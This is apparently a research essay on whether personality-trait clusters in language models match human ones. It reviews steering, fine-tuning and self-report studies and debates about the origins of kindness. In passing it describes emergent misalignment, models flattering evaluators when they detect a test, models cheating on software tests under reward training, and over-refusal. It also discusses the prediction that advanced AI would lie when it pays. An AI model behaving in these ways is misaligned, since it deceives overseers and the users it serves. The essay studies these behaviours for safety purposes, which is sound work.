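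That is why a disposition that survives training on Python isn't necessarily permanent. A fair test would train against the disposition, as Tice and colleagues did by fine-tuning their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All the models showed emergent misalignment, including the one given good examples throughout pretraining. Maini and colleagues found that training on school mathematics can undo safety fine-tuning just as easily. So there is good evidence that recent training strongly affects a model's dispositions, mixed evidence that early training has a special effect, and little evidence that the dispositions ever become fixed.

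## How closely trait correlations in models match those in people

Measuring a correlation between traits requires a group whose members differ. A hundred copies of one language model are not such a group, because their answers differ only through the random choice of words. Some researchers compare different models, as psychologists compare people, but there are few models and many have learned from much the same text. Others have one model play many characters, which measures its picture of human personality more than its own dispositions. Researchers can also change one trait in a single model, by steering or fine-tuning, and measure which other traits change. This is an experiment on one individual rather than a survey, but of the three methods it is the closest to what developers would do if they trained a model to be honest and hoped it would also become kind.

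### One model, many characters

Feng and colleagues told three models to act as people who were high or low on HEXACO traits and gave each character a 100-item questionnaire. They compared the correlations among the six traits with those of 500 people from Taiwan, Japan, Germany, Turkey and the Netherlands. The instructions balanced high and low settings, so a model that followed them exactly would show hardly any correlations, and any sizeable ones come from the model.

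Six traits give 15 correlations, and the study measured the similarity between those in people and those in models in three ways. Suppose three of the correlations are .1, .2 and .3 in people, and .2, .4 and .6 in a model. The matrix correlation is the correlation between the two lists. Here it is 1, because the model has the right pattern even though each of its correlations is twice as large. The Frobenius distance also reflects the difference in size. It is the square root of the summed squared differences, with each pair of traits counted twice because it appears twice in a full table, so here it is √(2 × .14), or .53. Sign agreement is the share of pairs whose correlations have the same sign in both lists.

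DeepSeek-V3.2 came closest to people on matrix correlation (.432) and distance (.882), while GPT-4o-mini had the best sign agreement (.691). Two groups of 100 people, compared with each other, scored .558, .820 and .719 on these measures. Llama 3.1 8B failed to match people, with a matrix correlation of .056 and a distance of 1.127.

DeepSeek therefore looks almost as human as another group of humans, but this comparison overstates the resemblance, because the human groups differ mostly as a result of their small size. A distance of .820 amounts to a typical difference of .15 per correlation, and chance alone would produce about .14 between two groups of 100. For a model with exactly the right correlations, only the human side of the comparison would be noisy, so the matrix correlation should be about √.558, or .75. DeepSeek's is well below this, though noise in its own scores may explain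 part of the gap. With only 15 pairs, a matrix correlation would also have to exceed about .51 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

Feng and colleagues also measured how the other five traits changed when a prompt changed one. For example, if a prompt lowers honesty by 2 standard deviations and agreeableness falls by .6, the coupling is .3. They compared these couplings with the corresponding slopes in 25,914 people. When prompts lowered a trait, the pattern of couplings roughly resembled the human pattern in all three models, with a cosine similarity (the same formula as the congruence coefficient) of about .55. When prompts raised a trait, the similarity was −.29 in GPT-4o-mini, −.11 in DeepSeek and about zero in Llama.

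This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that raising one good trait will raise the others. But chatbots already describe themselves favourably by default, so a prompt for high conscientiousness may have little room to improve those descriptions and may mostly make the model play an exaggeratedly tidy person instead of a pleasant assistant.

### Pushing one trait from the inside

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, made one for each Big Five trait. They recorded a model's average activity on 500 statements that fit the trait and on 500 that fit its opposite, and used the difference. In each of 13 models, they then raised the vector's strength in steps and scored the model's replies to everyday situations on all five traits.

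Steering one trait also moved the others. The paper's leakage score was .4 in Qwen3-8B, .6 in Gemma 3 27B and .7 in Gemma 3 12B. Blas and colleagues describe leakage as the movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but their formula averages correlations, so it measures how steadily the other traits follow the target, not how far they move. An even rise from 3.0 to 3.1 would count as much as an even rise from 3 to 5.

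In people, the Big Five tend to form two broader groups. Conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism go together, as do extraversion and openness. Blas and colleagues counted a pair of traits as matching this pattern only if the signs were right when they steered each trait in each direction. By that standard, 46% of cases matched, and no model matched on every pair. They conclude that the models depart from human psychology. But only one case in sixteen would meet this strict standard if all four signs were random, so the models had evidently picked up part of the human pattern.

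Agreeableness correlated with conscientiousness in 10 of the 13 models. Neuroticism correlated with low conscientiousness in only one, although it does in people. A model that relied on word meanings would also miss this correlation.

Other steering studies, however, found the same link between neuroticism and low conscientiousness that appears in people. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that the directions for "nervous" and "careless" point partly the same way, and suggests that the model learned this from text in which anxious people are inattentive. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B up and down on conscientiousness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model scored 2.9 points higher on conscientiousness and 2.9 points lower on neuroticism when steered up than when steered down.

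In that study, side effects were often as large as the intended effect, and much larger than human correlations would suggest. Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove them by making the five vectors perpendicular, so that no vector contained any part of another. Steering agreeableness in Llama then changed agreeableness by 3.7 points, but it still raised openness, conscientiousness and extraversion by 2.4 to 2.9 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.1. The other traits therefore moved 65–85% as far as agreeableness. In people, if a correlation of .33 between two traits came entirely from one causing the other, and both varied equally, changing the first would move the second 33% as far.

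Perpendicular vectors can still have overlapping effects. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet both raise the first number. If that number makes replies sound warm, and warm replies come across as both kind and calm, either vector will raise both traits. The scoring may add to the overlap, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the replies, and a bias towards a reply may raise its scores on every trait.

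Better engineering might separate the traits. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) computes each trait's vector after applying the earlier ones, and reports independent control of several traits. But *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that forcing the directions apart made steering much less effective, and in Bhandari and colleagues' study it made the writing less fluent. The overlap between the directions therefore seems useful to the model.

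The arrangement of these directions also survives harmful training. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions for the Big Five, the dark triad and tendencies such as flattery. The arrangement was much the same in well-behaved models and in copies with emergent misalignment. Removing the directions that separate socially good from bad behaviour raised misalignment above 40%, and strengthening them cut it below 3%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning shifts a model among characters it already represents, instead of changing how those characters are arranged. But the study compared models only with other models, so it doesn't show that the arrangement matches the one in people.

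### Self-reports before and after fine-tuning

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to six pretrained models and to the versions of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the fine-tuned versions, self-regulation (the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals) correlated positively with conscientiousness, agreeableness, openness and extraversion, and negatively with neuroticism. Most of these correlations match findings in people. In the pretrained models, only the correlations with conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliable, and they were about half as strong.

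Six models are a very small sample. Each answered every question 27 times under slightly different conditions, but repeated answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from independent individuals, so the trait correlations are less certain than the paper's margins of error imply.

The models have probably also read these questionnaires and many papers about them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained versions had read the same material and showed weaker links. Similar wording doesn't explain every correlation in people's answers either. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analysing questionnaires by their wording, describes a case where insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording of the items. Questions like these could help test whether a model has learned more than which sentences have similar wording.

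A general tendency to give self-flattering answers is a more serious problem, because it would make even unrelated traits correlate. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that language models give more flattering answers when they detect a test, and that their answers to different items correlate too strongly. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that the models differed mainly along one dimension. We would expect this if some models gave more flattering answers than others, but it could have other causes.

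Flattery would also explain Han and colleagues' results fairly well, since self-regulation was linked to every favourable trait in the fine-tuned models. The strongest link was with extraversion, although human studies of that link have mixed results. When the researchers told models to act as people with high self-regulation, self-reported agreeableness and openness fell. For these two traits, the correlation across answers therefore had the opposite sign from the effect of the instruction, which can also happen with people.

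### Self-reports and behaviour

Even if models' self-reported traits correlated exactly as people's do, that would matter little unless the self-reports described how the models behave. Han and colleagues gave 12 fine-tuned models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, two kinds of honesty, and sycophancy (the tendency to give in to a user's opinion). About 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Only 52% of those had the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed its sycophancy.

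However, the analysis compared repeated runs of each model with one another. Runs with the same weights differ mostly by chance, so self-reports had little real variation to predict. The largest models also did better. A Qwen model with 235 billion weights matched the human direction in 82% of cases and was the only model clearly above chance.

Contreras (2026) made the more natural comparison, between models, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding needless disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These did not match the Big Five, but questions about chatbot behavior were very unlikely to produce a human set of traits.

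People then rated samples of the models' replies. The self-reports correlated with these ratings at only .09 on average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at .40, but with 25 models even that is barely distinguishable from chance. The ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, so unreliable ratings can't explain the low correlations.

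Contreras's results are also a reason to be careful with automatic scoring. On responsiveness, models' self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The self-reports and the model ratings may both reflect a common picture of a good assistant that human readers don't recognise in the replies.

Personas affect behavior in some models, but a link between a trait and a behavior that holds in one model may be absent or reversed in another. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had models play characters who differed in agreeableness and measured how often each character gave in to a user's view. The correlation between agreeableness and giving in was .85 in OLMo 3 7B, near zero in the smallest Qwen 3 model and −.29 in Yi 6B.

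### A fair test on behaviour

A fair test would measure what models do rather than what they claim about themselves. Researchers would train one trait at a time, then measure the others in situations where the trained behaviour doesn't help and the model can't guess the right answer from how pleasant a trait sounds. They would use several tests per trait, have different judges score them, and give people the same tests so that both sets of correlations came from the same measurements.

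Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 tendencies, such as cooperation, spitefulness, power-seeking and sycophancy, and raised each in turn in three models by several methods, including fine-tuning on 50 examples. After each run, they measured all 24 from the model's replies to new questions. They had removed questions that tested more than one tendency, because those would have created artificial links. The other tendencies typically moved about a quarter as far as the one being raised.

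To compare the models with people, Hunter and colleagues matched each tendency to its nearest human trait and had Claude Opus 5.5 fill in the known correlations among those traits. These correlations predicted the side effects of fine-tuning with a rank correlation of .32, or .41 for the pairs most strongly linked in people. The side effects of training the same tendency in the other models predicted them better, at .71. Hunter and colleagues conclude that human trait correlations account for roughly half of the predictable pattern. The share is closer to a fifth if the correlations are squared to compare variance explained.

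That resemblance is real but modest, and knowledge of human traits added nothing to Claude's unaided guesses, which reached about .35 but may have relied on the same knowledge. No table of correlations could have predicted the side effects perfectly, because a correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, whereas the effect of training one tendency on another predicted the reverse effect at only .18. The models also drifted in characteristic ways whatever the training target, and that drift has nothing to do with how traits are related.

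Some of the mismatches between models and people involve traits that developers would like to occur together. Fine-tuning for cooperation made models less agreeable, less caring towards users and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human correlations predict. The increased compliance may be partly a matter of definition, since helping with a harmful request is a kind of cooperation. Dark traits don't always occur together either. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) strengthened features for the dark triad in Llama 3.3 70B and found that the model became more exploitative but not more deceptive, whereas Lulla and colleagues' fine-tuned models also lied more.

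Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment once, used a language model as the judge, and tested no people. Testing people as well is feasible. *ActTraitBench* (2026) measures the Big Five through decisions instead of self-descriptions, and tested its tasks on 94 people, whose choices agreed with their questionnaire scores. A sample that small gives only rough correlations, and the tasks do not measure honesty as a separate trait.

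## Whether a different cause removes the reason to expect similar clusters

Trait correlations in language models modestly resemble those in people. According to the objection from origins, the human correlations were no reason to expect even this, because human traits covary through genes, evolution and upbringing, and a model has none of these. The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that human correlations are evidence about a model's only if the same causes operate in both. That premise would be reasonable for two unrelated species, but it is much less reasonable for a language model because the model is trained on what people write about one another.

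### When a missing cause weakens an analogy

An argument from analogy infers from known similarities between two things that they are probably alike in some further way. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that one of the compounds he was testing, all chemically similar to morphine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and it did. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), which discusses both cases, explains that counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many similarities are irrelevant.

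The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The known similarities must be causally related to the predicted one, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that causal relationship. For example, physicists once explained heat conduction by analogy with a flowing fluid. The total amount of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard when physicists discovered that this isn't true of heat. The direct analogy between people and models is that their traits should cluster similarly because their minds work alike. It also fails Hesse's test if genes and upbringing are essential to the human clusters.

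But Hesse's test would also exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as giving light and melting metals. He predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points. Paul Bartha (2010) instead requires a clear connection between the properties in the familiar case, causal or otherwise, and no critical difference in the new one.

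Which differences between people and models matter depends on what is supposed to link the traits. If someone argues that inherited variation links impulsiveness with aggression in people and should therefore do so in models, the argument fails because models have no genes. That objection doesn't apply to an argument that relies only on behaviours changing together when they share an internal part.

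Biologists face a similar problem when they apply results from animals to people. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes an example from Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. To learn which animal was the better guide to humans, researchers compared how all three break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase only mice made the poisons harmless very effectively. The rat was therefore the better guide, though mice are just as closely related to us.

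The researchers avoided what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that rats are a good guide to humans, it seems we must already know how the poison affects humans, in which case we don't need the rats. Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where a difference would change the result. The circle is hard to escape in practice. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that some recent methods from economics require so much knowledge of the new population that researchers could work out the answer from that population alone.

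Researchers studying language models often don't need to extrapolate from people, because they can run experiments on a model that would be unethical on a person. Human correlations are most useful for predicting what researchers cannot yet test, such as the behaviour of models that have not been built. Even then, existing models may be a better guide than people, as they were when Hunter and colleagues predicted the side effects of fine-tuning.

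### Losing a reason to believe something

Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all swans are white. Simon, whom you trust, then tells you that Herbert is incompetent. You no longer have a good reason to believe Herbert's claim, but you haven't gained a reason to think it false, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls Simon's remark an undercutting defeater because it attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. If you had concluded from many sightings that all swans are white, seeing a black swan would give you a rebutting defeater.

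The objection from origins is meant to undercut the evidence from humans. Suppose that, before considering people, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that training her model to be honest will also make it kinder. She then learns that honest people tend to be kind and judges that this multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance to 63%. If the objection succeeds completely, she should go back to 30%. She would need evidence against the link in models to go lower, such as an experiment in which training for honesty left kindness unchanged or reduced it.

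She also might not have to return fully to her earlier view. On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. For example, if you have also seen a photograph of a black swan, Herbert's incompetence makes no difference.

According to Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, Scott Sturgeon thinks an undercutting defeater has an effect only in combination with a belief about what the original belief was based on. Casullo disagrees. On either view, the objection from origins does not weaken an expectation that never depended on models having human biology.

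### The route through text

The other argument for expecting human-like clusters follows a causal chain:

biology and upbringing → correlated traits in people → text about people → the model

A language model has no biology, but human biology is still at the start of the causal chain. A map can show a bay that waves carved, even though no waves ever touched the paper. The bay's origin is no reason to distrust the map. The map's accuracy depends on how well the surveyors measured the coast and how faithfully the printer copied their drawing.

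The cause of a correlation between human traits can affect a model only through the text the model is trained on, or through the choices of the people who train it and grade its replies. For example, honest people might tend to be kind because of their genes in one world and because of strict schooling in another. If people in both worlds wrote exactly the same text, and developers in both trained a model on it in the same way, they would get the same model.

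The human pattern helps shape the text that models are trained on, so it is some evidence about the models. The sceptics therefore go too far in concluding that it gives *no* reason to expect a similar pattern in them. How strong the evidence is depends on the later steps in the causal chain.

Text reflects people's traits imperfectly, because word meanings, writers' own traits and the habits of fiction shape it too. If a model learns its clusters from text, it should therefore learn the clusters that people *describe*, which may differ from the ones they have. For example, if writers wrongly portray worriers as careful, a model should learn to associate anxiety with carefulness.

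Sceptics could argue that "honest" and "kind" appear together in text mostly because both are words of praise. If so, the text is a reason to expect the cluster, but the human correlation adds little to it. The developer might then double the odds because of the human correlation instead of quadrupling them, which would put the chance at 46%.

The link between a model's training text and its behavior is also uncertain. Fine-tuning seems to draw on the associations a model has learned, but the extent varies widely between models.

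### Which causes have a counterpart in training

The table lists what each proposed cause of human clusters requires, whether training has anything similar, and what a model could learn from text even if it doesn't.

| Cause in people or animals | What it requires | Counterpart in training | What text could still carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared genes | Individuals who differ in variants that affect several traits | Partial: behaviours share weights, but copies of a model don't differ | Any resulting correlation that writers notice |
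| Mate choice | Couples who match across traits and have children | None | The resulting correlations, and ideas about who marries whom |
| Life strategies | Limited time and energy to divide between growth and reproduction | None | Stock figures such as the reckless youth and the prudent parent |
| Reputation | Partners who can leave, and who generalise from one lapse | Weak: graders usually judge one reply at a time | Gossip, references, and stories in which one lie ruins a good name |
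| Selection for combinations of traits | Heritable differences and unequal survival | Weak: developers drop some models and build on others | Descriptions of bold and timid characters |
| Developmental cascades | A learner whose behaviour affects what it learns next | Partial: a grader can reward only the answers a model produces | Life stories in which one trouble leads to another |
| Early deprivation | A period when experience has unusually lasting effects | Uncertain: the evidence on early training is mixed | Memoirs and case histories of neglected children |

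A cause with no counterpart in training can still shape the text a model learns from. If mate choice makes anxiety and heavy drinking run in the same families, doctors and novelists will write about such families. Text can also describe clusters that barely exist in people. There is little evidence that people divide into fast and slow types, but a model might still learn the two types because the reckless youth and the prudent parent are such familiar characters.

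The partial counterparts to the human causes could make a model's behaviours cluster even if it had never been trained on text about people. They give less reason to expect the same clusters as in humans, because the behaviours that share weights in a model might not be the ones that cluster in people.

### Innate drives and evolutionary history

Several researchers who doubt that AI systems will be kind argue from the origins of human kindness. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks human kindness depends on social instincts that evolution built into us. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie and cheat whenever that benefits it, unless somebody invents a way to prevent this. He argues that a system that searches for whatever actions achieve its goal will turn "it's bad to lie"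 into "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes doesn't think this describes present language models. In his view, they get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, and since most people aren't ruthless, neither are the models. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he similarly argues that models often act as if they wanted approval because they copy people, who have an innate drive for it. So Byrnes accepts that today's models pick up human traits from text, but he doubts that this influence will last.

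Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they could develop new sciences and technologies, as humanity did without anyone giving it training data. They would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he thinks the choice would have to depend on what achieves results. Over the centuries, more and more of what the models knew and did would come from this selection, and the influence of human text would fade away.

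A commenter on the essay reasonably replies that people also choose actions for their results, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. If a model can imitate those instincts, it might also imitate the way people learn and invent, and stay kind while doing so. Byrnes answers that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how future systems will learn, so it doesn't weaken the reason to expect human-like clusters in models that mostly imitate text.

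Nate Soares puts more weight on historical accident in *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022). He suggests that kind people had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances. But other things, such as a long record of honesty, could also have won them allies. This challenges the idea that good traits must go together, because a mind that won allies through honesty alone would not need kindness.

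Evolution may have favoured kindness for reasons that don't apply to AI. A comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who showed that cooperation can spread when similar individuals tend to meet. Suppose a kind act lowers the giver's fitness by 1 and raises a neighbour's by 3. Evolution then favours kindness only if kind people's probability of having a kind neighbour exceeds unkind people's by more than 1/3. Relatives often live near each other, so this condition could have held among our ancestors. The commenter doubts that a powerful AI would have a similar reason to treat its own choices as linked to ours.

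Soares also thinks empathy may depend on a quirk of the human brain. If people use the same mental processes to understand themselves and others, imagining someone else's pain can easily become painful. An AI might represent itself and people quite differently, and so never develop empathy. Even if it did become kind, it might later get rid of its kindness after noticing that it conflicted with its other goals.

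In a comment on *Niceness is unnatural*, a reviewer of essays on a rival theory agrees that human kindness arose by accident, but thinks only the finished design of the mind matters, so engineers could copy the useful parts without repeating evolution. The reviewer also expects that an AI that already valued altruism would try to resolve its inner conflicts in ways that preserved its altruism.

Soares lists details that an alien mind would probably get wrong, such as how long patience should last and which kinds of cheating matter. Another reply is that a language model doesn't have to invent these details, because novels, advice columns and court reports are full of them.

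A language model could know in detail how a kind person behaves without caring about anyone. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an imaginary debate about AI, discusses the comparison of a language model to an alien actress, who could play a kind woman without being anything like her. This is a serious worry about what a model would do if it stopped acting. But as long as the actress stays in character, her behaviour will show the character's traits together. The comparison is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the clusters will hold in new situations than to doubt that they will appear at all.

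In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from evolution, that training a system towards a target needn't make it want that target. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people don't make this their goal, and many use contraception. If he is right, training a model to be kind may fail to make it kind, but his argument is little help in predicting whether its other traits would change as well.

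### The case for learning history

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) disagrees with Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. He and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, an account of how values form that *The heritability of human values* criticises. According to the theory, evolution gave people fairly simple rewards, and each person's values grew out of what those rewards reinforced during their life. On this view, one person's learning is a better comparison for a model's training than the evolution of our species. Pope has also written an essay titled *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*.

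If shard theory is right, a model's lack of genes matters less than the sceptics think. Good traits could become linked in a model if training regularly rewarded them in the same situations. Similarly, a child who is praised both for owning up to a broken window and for comforting the neighbour might come to connect the two.

The strongest objection is that innate rewards may matter much more than shard theory allows. In the discussion of Soares's essay, a commenter who is evidently Byrnes agrees that learning within a lifetime is the right comparison, but argues that specific innate drives give most people, though not psychopaths, their social instincts. If he is right, a model without those drives could receive the same praise as a child and learn only to please whoever is grading it.

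Twin studies can't settle whether human values are innate or learned. A drive that everyone had to exactly the same degree would have a heritability of zero, however important it was. Heritable values could also develop through learning, for instance if some children inherit a stronger response to praise.

The causes in humans and language models may be more alike than they seem, because engineers could try to supply the drives that biology gave humans. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers how to build versions of human social drives into an AI system's code. If this worked, innate drives would have a counterpart in training.

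### The case for inherited characters

Both Marks and colleagues and the Center on Long-Term Risk put more weight on the characters a model learns from text. This view best explains why a few examples can change behaviour on unrelated subjects. Even *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* acknowledges the view's success and grants that concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" correspond to something real among the characters a model can play. But it considers the theory incomplete for both present and future systems.

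The main reason to doubt that models will have similar clusters is that developers increasingly train them by rewarding results instead of having them imitate text. *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* links different training objectives to different kinds of bad behaviour. For instance, a model rewarded only for passing software tests might learn to cheat on them in ways that no human character would.

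Defenders can reply that this later training starts with a model that already has many human characters, so rewards may select among them instead of creating something new. OpenAI's experiments partly support this, since rewarding a model for wrong answers made it behave badly on other subjects too. But they don't show what would happen if the rewards continued for much longer.

### Experiments that could separate the views

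Researchers could test whether language models learn trait clusters from text by changing which traits go together in it. They might write documents about 1,000 invented people, of whom 400 are honest and kind, 400 are neither, 100 are only honest and 100 are only kind. The correlation between the traits is then .6. In a second set, 100 people would be honest and kind, 100 neither, 400 only honest and 400 only kind, for a correlation of −.6. Both sets contain 500 honest people and 500 kind ones, so they differ only in how the traits are combined.

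The researchers would pretrain one model on each set, along with the same ordinary text, then fine-tune both on honesty alone and measure their kindness. If the link between honesty and kindness comes from text, kindness should rise more in the first model than in the second. If it comes from something else, kindness should change equally in both.

The models would also respond alike if the ordinary text outweighed the documents about invented people, so there would have to be many such documents. Tice and colleagues changed models' choices with documents making up about 1% of the training text, which suggests that the experiment is feasible. An arbitrary pair of traits, such as punctuality and a fondness for cats, would make the result easier to interpret. Ordinary text probably contains little about that combination, so any link between them in the model would almost certainly come from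 the new documents.

An experiment with agents that have never seen human text would test how much learning history matters. Several hundred simulated agents could start with different random weights and learn to find food in a shared world, where they can tell each other the food's location and give some away. Researchers would then check whether the agents that report truthfully also share more when they gain nothing by it. A correlation would show that good traits can become linked without genes or human text, as Turner and Pope's view allows. Finding no correlation would be harder to interpret, because the simulated world might be too simple for anything like character to develop.

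The same experiment could test Soares's idea about empathy. Half of the agents would use one network to predict their own behaviour and others', and the rest would use two separate networks. If empathy depends on using the same network for both, the first group should share more. One commenter on Soares's essay thinks experiments like these can now test whether niceness develops reliably, and points to a project, aintelope, that aims to run them.

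Researchers could test Byrnes's prediction by rewarding a pretrained model for a very long time on a task judged only by results, such as making a profit in a simulated business. At intervals they would copy the model, train the copy to be more honest, and measure how much kinder the copy became. They would give a second model the same amount of training on ordinary text, to check whether long training of any kind weakens the link between honesty and kindness.

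Byrnes would expect honesty training to have less and less effect on kindness as the business training went on. If the rewards only select among human characters, the model might become greedy and cruel, but its traits should still change together. A model that lied whenever it was profitable but was otherwise as kind as before would be closer to what Byrnes has in mind. Suppose kindness at first rises by .4 for each unit of honesty, then by .3 after 10,000 steps of business training and by .2 after 20,000. If the figure for the second model stays at .4, that would be good evidence of dilution, even though no experiment could run for as long as Byrnes's sealed box.
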